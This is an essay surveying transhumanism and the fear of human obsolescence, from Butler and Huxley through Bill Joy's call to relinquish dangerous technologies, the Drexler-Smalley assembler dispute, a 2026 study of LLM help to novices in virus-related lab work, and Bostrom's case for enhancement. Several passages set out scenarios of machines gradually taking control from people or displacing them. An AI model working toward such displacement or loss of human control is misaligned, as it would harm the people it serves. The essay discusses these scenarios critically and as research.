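# Transhumanism and the fear that advanced technology will make humans obsolete

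## What the worry is and where it came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. British scientists sketched the idea in the 1920s, and a small movement organised around it in the 1990s. Since about 2000, technologists, philosophers and theologians have debated it alongside the related fear that advanced technology will make humans obsolete.

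"Obsolete" is a slippery word for what people fear, because it runs together three outcomes: replacement, redundancy and alteration.

Replacement means that humans die out, or lose control of the future to machines or to their own altered descendants. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", presents a crude version in which a robot workforce destroys its makers. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom places the play alongside much older stories about artificial servants, such as the golem of Jewish legend.

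Redundancy means that humans survive but nobody needs their work, judgement or effort. The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders told a story of this kind about Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander in the Korean War. In Christian Fuchs's retelling in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, a computer worked out whether the United States should intervene, counting the lives at stake as profit or loss. MacArthur kept his post but had nothing left to decide. Anders used exaggeration as a method, so the story is safer to use as an illustration than as military history.

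Alteration means humans changing themselves so much that people dispute whether the result is still human. The usual example is uploading, in which technicians scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run a model of the brain on a powerful computer. If this worked, a mind with the person's memories and personality would exist as software. Bostrom reports that transhumanists themselves disagree about whether the original person would have survived.

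A person can fear one of these outcomes and welcome another. According to Alexander Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, some transhumanists expect machine intelligence to quickly surpass human intelligence and see merging minds with computers as humanity's only hope of surviving it. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the odds that humanity will destroy itself in the next hundred years at about one in six, yet he looks forward to people becoming "something beyond the humanity of today". Someone else could welcome a life without compulsory work but refuse every implant.

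The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* groups transhumanists with "antihumanists", who think humans are too destructive to deserve their place on earth. It does so because both groups expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear. This seems hasty, since the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, which sets out the movement's aims, favours wide personal choice about enhancement, and many people could choose to decline it.

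### The terms

Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, defines transhumanism today as a philosophy and social movement which holds that fundamentally improving the human condition through science and technology is both possible and desirable. Both parts of the definition are needed because many people think such changes are possible but dread them. Thomas sorts the movement's aims into longer life, greater intelligence and greater wellbeing, and observes that wellbeing gets the least attention, perhaps because it is much harder to measure than lifespan. Transhumanists also differ over means. Some, such as the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, look to biotechnology, while others hope to move the mind into a digital medium. It is difficult to count transhumanists, since de Grey and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, two of the people outsiders most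 often call transhumanists, both reject the label.

Enhancement means raising a capacity above its healthy level, as opposed to treating disease. This distinction weakens the popular argument that humans are already cyborgs. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reported in 1999 that about 10 percent of Americans were cyborgs in the technical sense, because they had pacemakers, artificial joints or similar devices. Those devices restore a function, so they show that people accept machines inside the body, but not that people accept powers no healthy body has. Some cases are hard to classify. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, he could call it prevention, and a critic could answer that ordinary susceptibility to a virus is not an illness.

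Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. (Thomas defines "transhuman" the same way, though the futurist FM-2030 had used the word for a transitional figure on the way to posthumanity.) Even someone with an ordinary mind would count as posthuman if they stayed healthy for three centuries. Superintelligence is a much higher standard, since it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

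Critical posthumanism is an academic movement whose members question the idea of a fixed and special human nature. Despite its name, it is not a branch of transhumanism. One of its best-known texts is Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), which used the cyborg as a symbol of "transgressed boundaries". Critical posthumanists are often hostile to transhumanism, and Thomas draws partly on their ethics in his own attack on it.

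The International Theological Commission, in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), draws the same distinction from a Catholic point of view, while granting that the definitions are still somewhat fluid. It describes transhumanists as people who want to redesign the human being and overcome ageing and even death (paragraph 14). In its account, they keep the human individual at the centre and trust technical progress uncritically, and it calls their quest for immortality naive and arrogant. According to paragraph 15, adherents of posthumanism "in the strict sense" doubt that any human form deserves preserving, stress hybrids of human and machine, and reject the human-centred outlook that transhumanists retain. The Commission calls this escapism and finds "a radical devaluation of the human" at its root.

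The division is sound in outline, but transhumanists and critical posthumanists both deny that human nature is fixed. Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, called it "just one point along an evolutionary pathway". The two groups disagree about the idea of an individual who chooses what to become, which transhumanists keep and critical posthumanists want to dismantle. The charge of naivety is more open to dispute, since the 1998 Declaration acknowledges "serious risks". Thomas doubts that this acknowledgement is very serious, because a study which found that the dangers outweighed the benefits would contradict the ideology.

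Writers do not keep to these meanings. Fuchs, for instance, classifies Kurzweil under "post-humanism", though Kurzweil would be a transhumanist by the Commission's definitions.

### From Butler to Kurzweil

Samuel Butler set out much of the argument in June 1863, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter was titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machines. He proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected humans to live as horses and dogs do now, comfortable and kindly treated, because the machines would still need people to build, feed and repair them.

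Butler's humans lose their supremacy but still have plenty of work to do. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because he also imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines" in the letter. He later reused the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as John Osborne notes in an entry for the history site House Divided, and Darwin took offence.

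In the 1920s the proposal changed from breeding machines to improving people. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, in *Daedalus* (1923), foresaw a society that would use genetics to make its members taller, healthier and smarter, and would grow babies in artificial wombs. J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), speculated about bionic implants and colonies in space. Bertrand Russell was gloomier in *Icarus* (1924). He thought that without more kindliness in the world, technical power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another.

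The name "transhumanism" came from the biologist Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general. Bostrom and many others date it to 1927, but Dunér shows from Huxley's papers that Huxley first wrote it down in a private note on 11 February 1951. He had found "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, and he used "transhumanism" in a public lecture that April. A few others, including the French engineer Jean Coutrot, had already used the word for their own ideas. The mistaken date probably arose because Huxley reissued a 1927 book in 1957, the year of his essay on transhumanism.

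Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015) compares man to somebody suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, who cannot refuse the job. He argues that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual powers, so the first task is to find out what human nature can do. His means are education, better surroundings, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development. The essay hardly mentions machines. Eugenics, which Huxley supported elsewhere, has since troubled the movement's reputation. The dispute about altering humans already appears on the last page. Huxley describes "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and a few lines later promises an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct early human, without explaining how both can be true.

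Anders published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* in 1956, a year before Huxley's essay appeared. Anna Pollman explains in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that "antiquatedness" would be the more literal translation, though it sounds odd in English. The first English edition, announced for December 2025 in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), uses "obsolescence". A reviewer in Against the Current (2026) says many readers now treat Anders as a fundamental thinker for the present.

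Günther Anders wrote about "Promethean shame", named after the Titan who stole fire for mankind. Fabio Grigenti's *Günther Anders – Shame and Apparatus* describes it as what people feel when they see the embarrassingly high quality of the things they have made. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* gives the example of Charlie Chaplin's factory hand in *Modern Times*, who cannot keep up with the assembly line and falls into the machine. In its most extreme form, people are ashamed of not being things themselves and come to prefer what was made over its maker. Anders paired this shame with a "Promethean gap", meaning that people can produce far more than they can imagine or feel, above all the atom bomb.

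On this account, people may come to see themselves as obsolete before any machine has taken their jobs. Fuchs uses the idea to criticize Kurzweil, reading his hope of living on inside computers as an extreme form of the same inferiority complex. Fuchs may be right about some people's motives, but a person can want to live longer without envying a machine, and people's motives don't settle whether the life they hope for would be a good one.

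Butler's one reassurance was that machines could not reproduce without us. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good undercut it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, in an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". It is hard to dispute that a machine meeting Good's definition could design better machines. But an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that progress slows to a crawl, and this doesn't follow from the definition. Bostrom found that transhumanists in 2005 were still divided over whether to expect any sudden break.

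The ideas found an organised following in California. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. Their mailing list introduced many people to transhumanism. The early extropians leaned libertarian, and one sympathetic critic complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that this left them with little to say about fairness or safety. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to include people of all political views and to win academic respect. Bostrom's history is so partly an account of his own side, though he admits that some critics had found the earlier groups cultish.

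Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999, and it extrapolates from past technological growth. Computing power had doubled roughly every 18 months to two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, and Kurzweil documented similar exponential growth in other technologies. Bostrom lists him among those who gave reasons to think machines could match human general reasoning by the middle of this century. The forecast holds only if this growth continues and raw computing power can be turned into intelligence.

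### The positions and the four questions

Since 2000 the debate has divided into roughly five positions. The computer scientist Bill Joy called on people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Transhumanists want safe enhancement for everyone who chooses it, and Bostrom has combined that hope with warnings about superintelligence. Successionists, who count the roboticist Hans Moravec as a forerunner, hold that it would be acceptable or even good for machines to take humanity's place. Secular critics object out of concern for human nature, equality or the distribution of power. Religious critics such as the Commission object that human life is a gift, although some believers have become transhumanists themselves.

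These people differ in what they value, and no experiment will settle that. They also disagree about questions on which evidence has some bearing. One is whether enhancement can keep pace with machines. If it can't, altering people won't protect them from being replaced, and a modest gain in human intelligence would help little against Good's intelligence explosion. Another is whether people would keep their wages and political influence. Butler answered this too easily, because he expected kindness from machines that needed human labour and did not discuss machines that didn't need it. A separate question is whether life would keep its purpose, since people with a secure income and a vote might still find nothing left that only they could do.

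The last question is whether people can give up a technology at all. Butler wanted every machine destroyed and suspected it was already too late. Joy asked only for limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and his proposal can be tested against the record of past attempts at such restraint.

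## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) was the cover story of the April issue of Wired, a magazine that normally celebrated new technology. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had led the design of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. Warnings about runaway progress usually came from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, as the reporter John Markoff (2000) pointed out, so few people expected one from a leading computer engineer. In the same weeks, Fortune ran a cheerful cover article by Joy, "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that the Fortune article dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with forces that would be harder to control.

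### How Joy came to the worry

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing to the philosopher John Searle that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. A machine could displace people without being conscious, so Searle's objection would not have settled the matter.

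Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, and one passage troubled Joy most. It describes a hypothetical future in which computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control of them.

If machines make the decisions, the author expects people to hand over one decision after another because machines get better results, without a revolt or a formal surrender. Eventually the system would be too complex for anyone to run without the machines, and switching them off would "amount to suicide".

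If people keep control, it will belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted one would look after everybody, supply wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to the dissatisfied. People might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals. Samuel Butler had imagined much the same life for humans under machines.

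Kurzweil's readers don't learn until they turn the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Over 17 years, his bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but admits that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". Joy was right to judge the reasoning separately from the actions. The argument about drift is the better half of the passage because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and each step benefits the people who take it. The other half works only if the elite can ignore everyone else completely, which Kaczynski mostly assumes rather than shows.

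Joy then found similar reasoning in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* by Hans Moravec, a far more respectable author. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two American continents, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thinks robots could eliminate people through prices, without having to attack them. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices until biological humans could no longer afford to live.

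Moravec limits this prediction to a completely free market. He grants that governments could tax robot industries and support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". His view that robots will succeed us therefore depends on this protection eventually failing, and the passage Joy quotes gives no reason to expect that.

Joy took his collection of quotations to Danny Hillis, co-founder of a company that built an early parallel supercomputer. Hillis said that the changes involved in merging with robots would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, and if Kaczynski's account of drift is right, it should not have, because the drift happens as people get used to gradual changes.

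### Why he thought these technologies were different

Joy's case for stopping research depends mainly on the danger he sees in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), which he explains by contrasting them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. This danger is different from the one Kaczynski and Moravec describe, that machines might displace people.

Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered microbe, a microscopic machine or a robot might copy itself, so its numbers could keep growing after a single release. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and he knew that runaway copying on them could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. He expected it to do much more harm in the physical world.

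The older weapons were also hard to make. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes usually required large-scale work. Joy thought that people would need only knowledge to misuse GNR, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit, through small advances that each looked sensible.

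If a weapon copies itself, the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker can afford to build. If commerce also spreads the knowledge needed to make one, many people can try, and only one of them has to be malicious or careless. Joy's example is Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by his family's murder, releases a disease that kills selectively.

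Of the three fields, Joy's argument fits genetics best, because microbes already copy themselves without a factory. Robots need manufactured processors and motors, so it is hard to see how one person with the right knowledge could start a robot species. In nanotechnology, the machines Joy feared did not exist.

The idea for those machines came from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He imagined "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He warned that if such devices could copy themselves and got loose, tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem, and Joy believed that a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

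Joy had earlier put the idea aside because physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, was now practical. This was a weak reason, because a molecule that works as a switch can't build anything, let alone a copy of itself.

Joy mixes another worry in with his fear of mass destruction. He doubts that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He also fears that people might use genetic engineering to split into several unequal species, which would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy depends. These outcomes would not require an accident or an attack, and everyone involved might have chosen them. They also depend little on self-replication or easily available knowledge. Someone could accept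 everything Joy says about engineered plagues and still agree with Hillis, who said he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

### The alternatives he rejected

Some people proposed escaping the danger by settling space with probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star, though self-replicating machines are part of that danger. Joy asks who would take responsibility for the people left behind, most of humanity, and he suspects that the colonists would take their problems with them.

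Others proposed shields against dangerous technologies. Drexler, for example, had suggested a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replies that such a system could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere. He extends this argument to genetics and robotics, saying the side effects of developing a shield would be at least as dangerous as the technology itself. The objection has some force against Drexler's shield, which would consist of the same kind of machine as the threat. It is much less convincing for disease, since vaccines and outbreak monitoring are also shields and don't threaten to destroy the biosphere.

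Joy dismisses both options and calls relinquishment the only realistic alternative. He means that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He never lists the research he would stop, and says that people would first have to agree on what they want and where they are heading.

Joy is more definite about enforcement. Inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would lose some of their secrecy, so Joy suggests new forms of protection for their intellectual property in exchange. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would have to report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. Joy expects strong resistance to the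 loss of privacy and freedom. He thinks verification would be difficult because GNR research has no clear line between commercial and military work. In nuclear research the two were reasonably separable, and bomb tests could be detected by their radioactivity.

Joy's main precedent is the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. Kurzweil and Bostrom joined the dispute over whether that precedent holds. The first reactions to the essay were doubtful. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called it a landmark but described its verification scheme as not very practical. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, noted that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment itself. Joy himself told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

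### Whether he left society out

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the quickest reply. He told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually by insisting that the next generation was really different. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims in general, but Joy had named a specific difference, self-replication, which Myhrvold's remark doesn't address.

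John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid gave a more careful reply in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accuse Joy of tunnel vision because he predicts where the technology will go but leaves out the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who will push back. They say that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the later ones trivial. In their view, Joy's steps from a peptide that copies itself to a robot species, or from genetic engineering to a white plague, are enormous.

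Brown and Duguid's main example is nuclear power. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, describes a physicist's 1940 prediction that uranium would soon power homes, cars and family rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops ran into similar trouble. The company behind a modified corn called StarLink earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions because the corn had contaminated other crops.

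The examples show that people can stop a technology that seemed unstoppable shortly before. But they all involve products that need customers and permits, and a power station is hard to hide. Nuclear weapons need no customers, and Joy could point out that the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs by 1955. A lone attacker with an engineered virus would need even less cooperation from society than a government with a weapons programme.

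Brown and Duguid's reply on self-replication is stronger. They compare Joy to Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would have multiplied 256 times while food production grew only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food kept pace. They argue that every replicator depends on its surroundings. Even a natural virus destroys the hosts it needs if it kills too efficiently. Artificial replicators, they argue, would start out weak and in carefully controlled conditions, which people could use to keep them in check.

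This argument works well against gray goo but less well against disease, because the environment is then the human population. A virus could also kill a large part of humanity long before it ran short of hosts. Brown and Duguid answer that people, unlike seaweed, can organise against an infection. They admit that terrible damage is possible and deny only that it would end humanity.

They are less fair about Joy's remedy, which they describe as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. He asked for that, but he also asked for international verification on a scale nobody had tried, which is the kind of new institution they recommend. They also think a warning like his can be a "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, since it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. If so, Joy's alarm was one of the social forces they accused him of overlooking. Their remaining disagreement is about how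 frightened people should be, and they have a point, because exaggerated threats can make civil liberties seem expendable and Joy's inspections would have intruded considerably on privacy.

### The dispute over assemblers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought the nanotechnology Joy feared was impossible. According to the subheading of his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Drexler's tiny robots will "never" arrive.

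Smalley's article describes an assembler as a machine with fingers that move single atoms. These fingers would be too fat, because a chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and all the fingers needed to control it wouldn't fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would cling to the finger that carried it and often couldn't be released in the right spot. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that these objections apply to mechanosynthesis, the building of molecules by mechanical positioning, not to self-replication. They are right, and every living cell shows that molecular machinery can copy itself.

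Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters that Baum (2003) introduced for a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that carry out and direct much of the chemistry in cells, position reactive molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that nothing made this way could include steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He said assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

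Drexler then described a factory in which computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, without enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. He said that holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley disagreed, arguing that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the intended one. He suspected that very few products could be made reliably this way.

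The exchange did not settle whether assemblers could be built, because neither man could point to a working machine or to a proof that one was impossible. If Smalley was right, though, any self-copying molecular machine would have to work in water and be more or less alive, with the weaknesses of living things. That would narrow Joy's fear of gray goo to a fear of engineered organisms.

Drexler soon gave up much of the gray goo scenario. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published a paper arguing that factories that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he calls gray goo an "obsolete distraction", though he says that physical law does not forbid it. He would rather people pictured a bulky machine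 no more mobile than a desktop printer.

This removes most of the reason to fear a laboratory accident, since engineers are unlikely to create by mistake something that is hard to create on purpose. It doesn't address people who want to cause destruction. Drexler says the main danger is what people will choose to do with powerful technologies, which is close to Joy's view.

### Joy's forecasts in 2026

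Joy wrote that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". That period ended in 2020, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described. Joy also expected molecular electronics to mature and become enormously lucrative by about 2010, but chipmakers stayed with silicon. A quarter of a century without an assembler doesn't prove Smalley's claim that one could never be built. Drexler had warned in 2003 that a collection of uncoordinated science projects would not produce one.

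Joy's forecast about computing power has done better. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as a personal computer in 2000. That would take about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. Dixon put the speed of a personal computer in 2000 at about 1,000 MHz, or very roughly a billion simple operations per second, which makes Joy's target about a million billion. Clock speeds stopped rising at the old rate within a few years, and engineers turned to running many processors in parallel. Specialised AI chips now pass the target if one counts low-precision arithmetic, but an ordinary laptop remains far below it.

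Joy inferred that this much computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that a robot species would then be "only a small step" away. Brown and Duguid thought this absurd. They wrote in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning ability or linguistic competence. They also cited a conference where robotics experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace human beings as zero on a scale of zero to five.

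Their judgement about language now looks mistaken. By the summer of 2025, beginners in a biology laboratory were typing questions to AI systems about 23 times a day and getting step-by-step instructions. But the step from intelligent robots to self-replicating ones, which Joy called small, still looks large, since no robot can make another from raw materials. Joy may have been more accurate about machine intelligence than about machine reproduction, although his argument for danger relied more on reproduction.

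Joy's claim that knowledge alone could enable mass destruction is the hardest to check. Nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe in this way, but such an event would probably be rare even if he was right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on part of the question. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses.

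The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not LLMs. The researchers set five tasks that together served as a model for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants could largely choose which to attempt, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

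Only 4 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, against 5 people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. In the LLM group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

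So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the LLM group to finish, so they overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much the LLMs would help. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the participants' models often got wrong. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

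The group without LLMs is just as informative about Joy's claim. Its members could look up almost anything on the public internet, and the researchers gave them the laboratory and materials that Joy thought would hardly matter. About 93 percent still failed to complete the central tasks, so knowledge alone was not enough for beginners.

But Joy was more afraid of trained scientists than of beginners. The killer in Herbert's novel is a molecular biologist, and Joy remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. The trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so it doesn't show how much an LLM would help a trained biologist who wanted to do harm.

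## The transhumanist case for enhancing human beings

Joy counted the alteration of human beings among the dangers of new technology. Nick Bostrom, who wrote his main papers on the subject as a philosopher at Oxford, thinks it could be very good for most people now alive. He limits this claim in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008), saying that some possible posthuman lives would be very good but admitting that others would be wretched. He also leaves aside whether the change is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society. The paper answers people who think posthuman lives would be worse than ours, or that no human being could benefit from changing so much.

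The argument therefore shows at most that the goal is worth wanting, not that anyone should develop the technology. Joy and many later critics doubt that the goal is worth wanting.

### Health, intelligence and emotion

Bostrom gives three examples of capacities that would make someone posthuman if technology raised them far enough: healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special abilities such as understanding music or jokes. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. Bostrom argues that people already want more of all three, so wanting much more extends ordinary values.

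People show how much they value healthspan when they buy air bags, fund medical research and demand higher wages for dangerous work. Their survey answers are less consistent. In one American poll, only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or longer, yet 64 percent thought living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people use the first question to show that they have come to terms with death. A simpler explanation is that respondents were told to base that answer on what they expected their own old age to be like, and many people expect to be frail.

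He gives more weight to the views of the very old, who know what life at their age is like. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would trade for excellent health. About 41 percent would give up none, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. This is good evidence against the idea that people have had enough of life by 85 or 90. It is weaker evidence about living to 300, because no one has lived that long.

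His evidence on cognition is thinner. He observes that gifted musicians usually work harder at music than people with no ear for it, and infers that extra ability doesn't lose value the way extra money does for a millionaire. But he admits that this is anecdotal and that the musicians may be gifted partly because they wanted to be. The case for enhancing emotion is even harder to make, because people disagree about which emotional character is best. He compares us to children who can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

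Bostrom also argues from our ignorance of posthuman life. In *Transhumanist Values*, he suggests that we may be no better at imagining it than chimpanzees are at imagining human philosophy. Beings with greater capacities could live in many more ways than we can, and he sees no reason why the best of these should all be open to us. Some very good lives are therefore likely to be possible only for such beings. But they could probably also live worse lives than any human has led, and the argument doesn't show how to avoid them.

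### Whether you would survive the change

Someone can agree that a posthuman life would be good and still not want it, because the person living it might be somebody else. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who admits that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. Turning Bloggs into Haydn might do Bloggs no good, because it would erase his memories, aims and personality.

Becoming posthuman need not erase any of these. If a treatment stopped a person from ageing overnight, she might worry that it would go wrong, but she would have no reason to worry that its success would turn her into someone else. Bostrom is more careful about changes that increase intelligence or deepen feeling. He thinks a person would most clearly survive if she gained new abilities while keeping and using her old ones, and if the change happened gradually, in steps she freely chose. She should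 also keep her memories and many of her desires and relationships, and see the change as part of her life story.

His own illustration doesn't quite fit these conditions. Early on, when his imagined person's abilities are still within the normal human range, the person gives up weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who talk about more serious things than football. People often drift away from friends in this way without becoming someone else. But by the age of 170, the person speaks a language for thoughts that unenhanced people can't have, and few old friendships seem likely to last.

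Bostrom argues mainly by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has much greater mental powers than she had as an infant, and very different feelings. If the infant survived this change by a loose standard of identity, an adult should be able to survive becoming posthuman by the same standard. By a strict standard, the infant did not survive. But people don't think it is bad for a child to grow up, so failing to survive in that strict sense can't be much of a misfortune.

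The comparison counts against the claim that change this large must be a kind of death. It doesn't show that the change would be as good for an adult as for an infant, who has no marriage, promises or half-finished work to lose. Bostrom grants that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay human. He treats this as a special case, since greater abilities would help people keep most of their commitments. The comparison also does little to defend uploading, because a child grows up in one living body and an uploaded person would leave hers behind.

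### The Reversal Test

People often prefer an option simply because it is the one they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the reliable service and the cheaper, unreliable one. About 60 percent of customers with reliable service and about 58 percent of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6 percent of each group chose the service the other group had.

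Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias explains much of the opposition to enhancement, and they propose a test for it. When someone says that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels of any trait can meet that description, so they should explain why this one does. If they can't, they may prefer the present level only because they are used to it.

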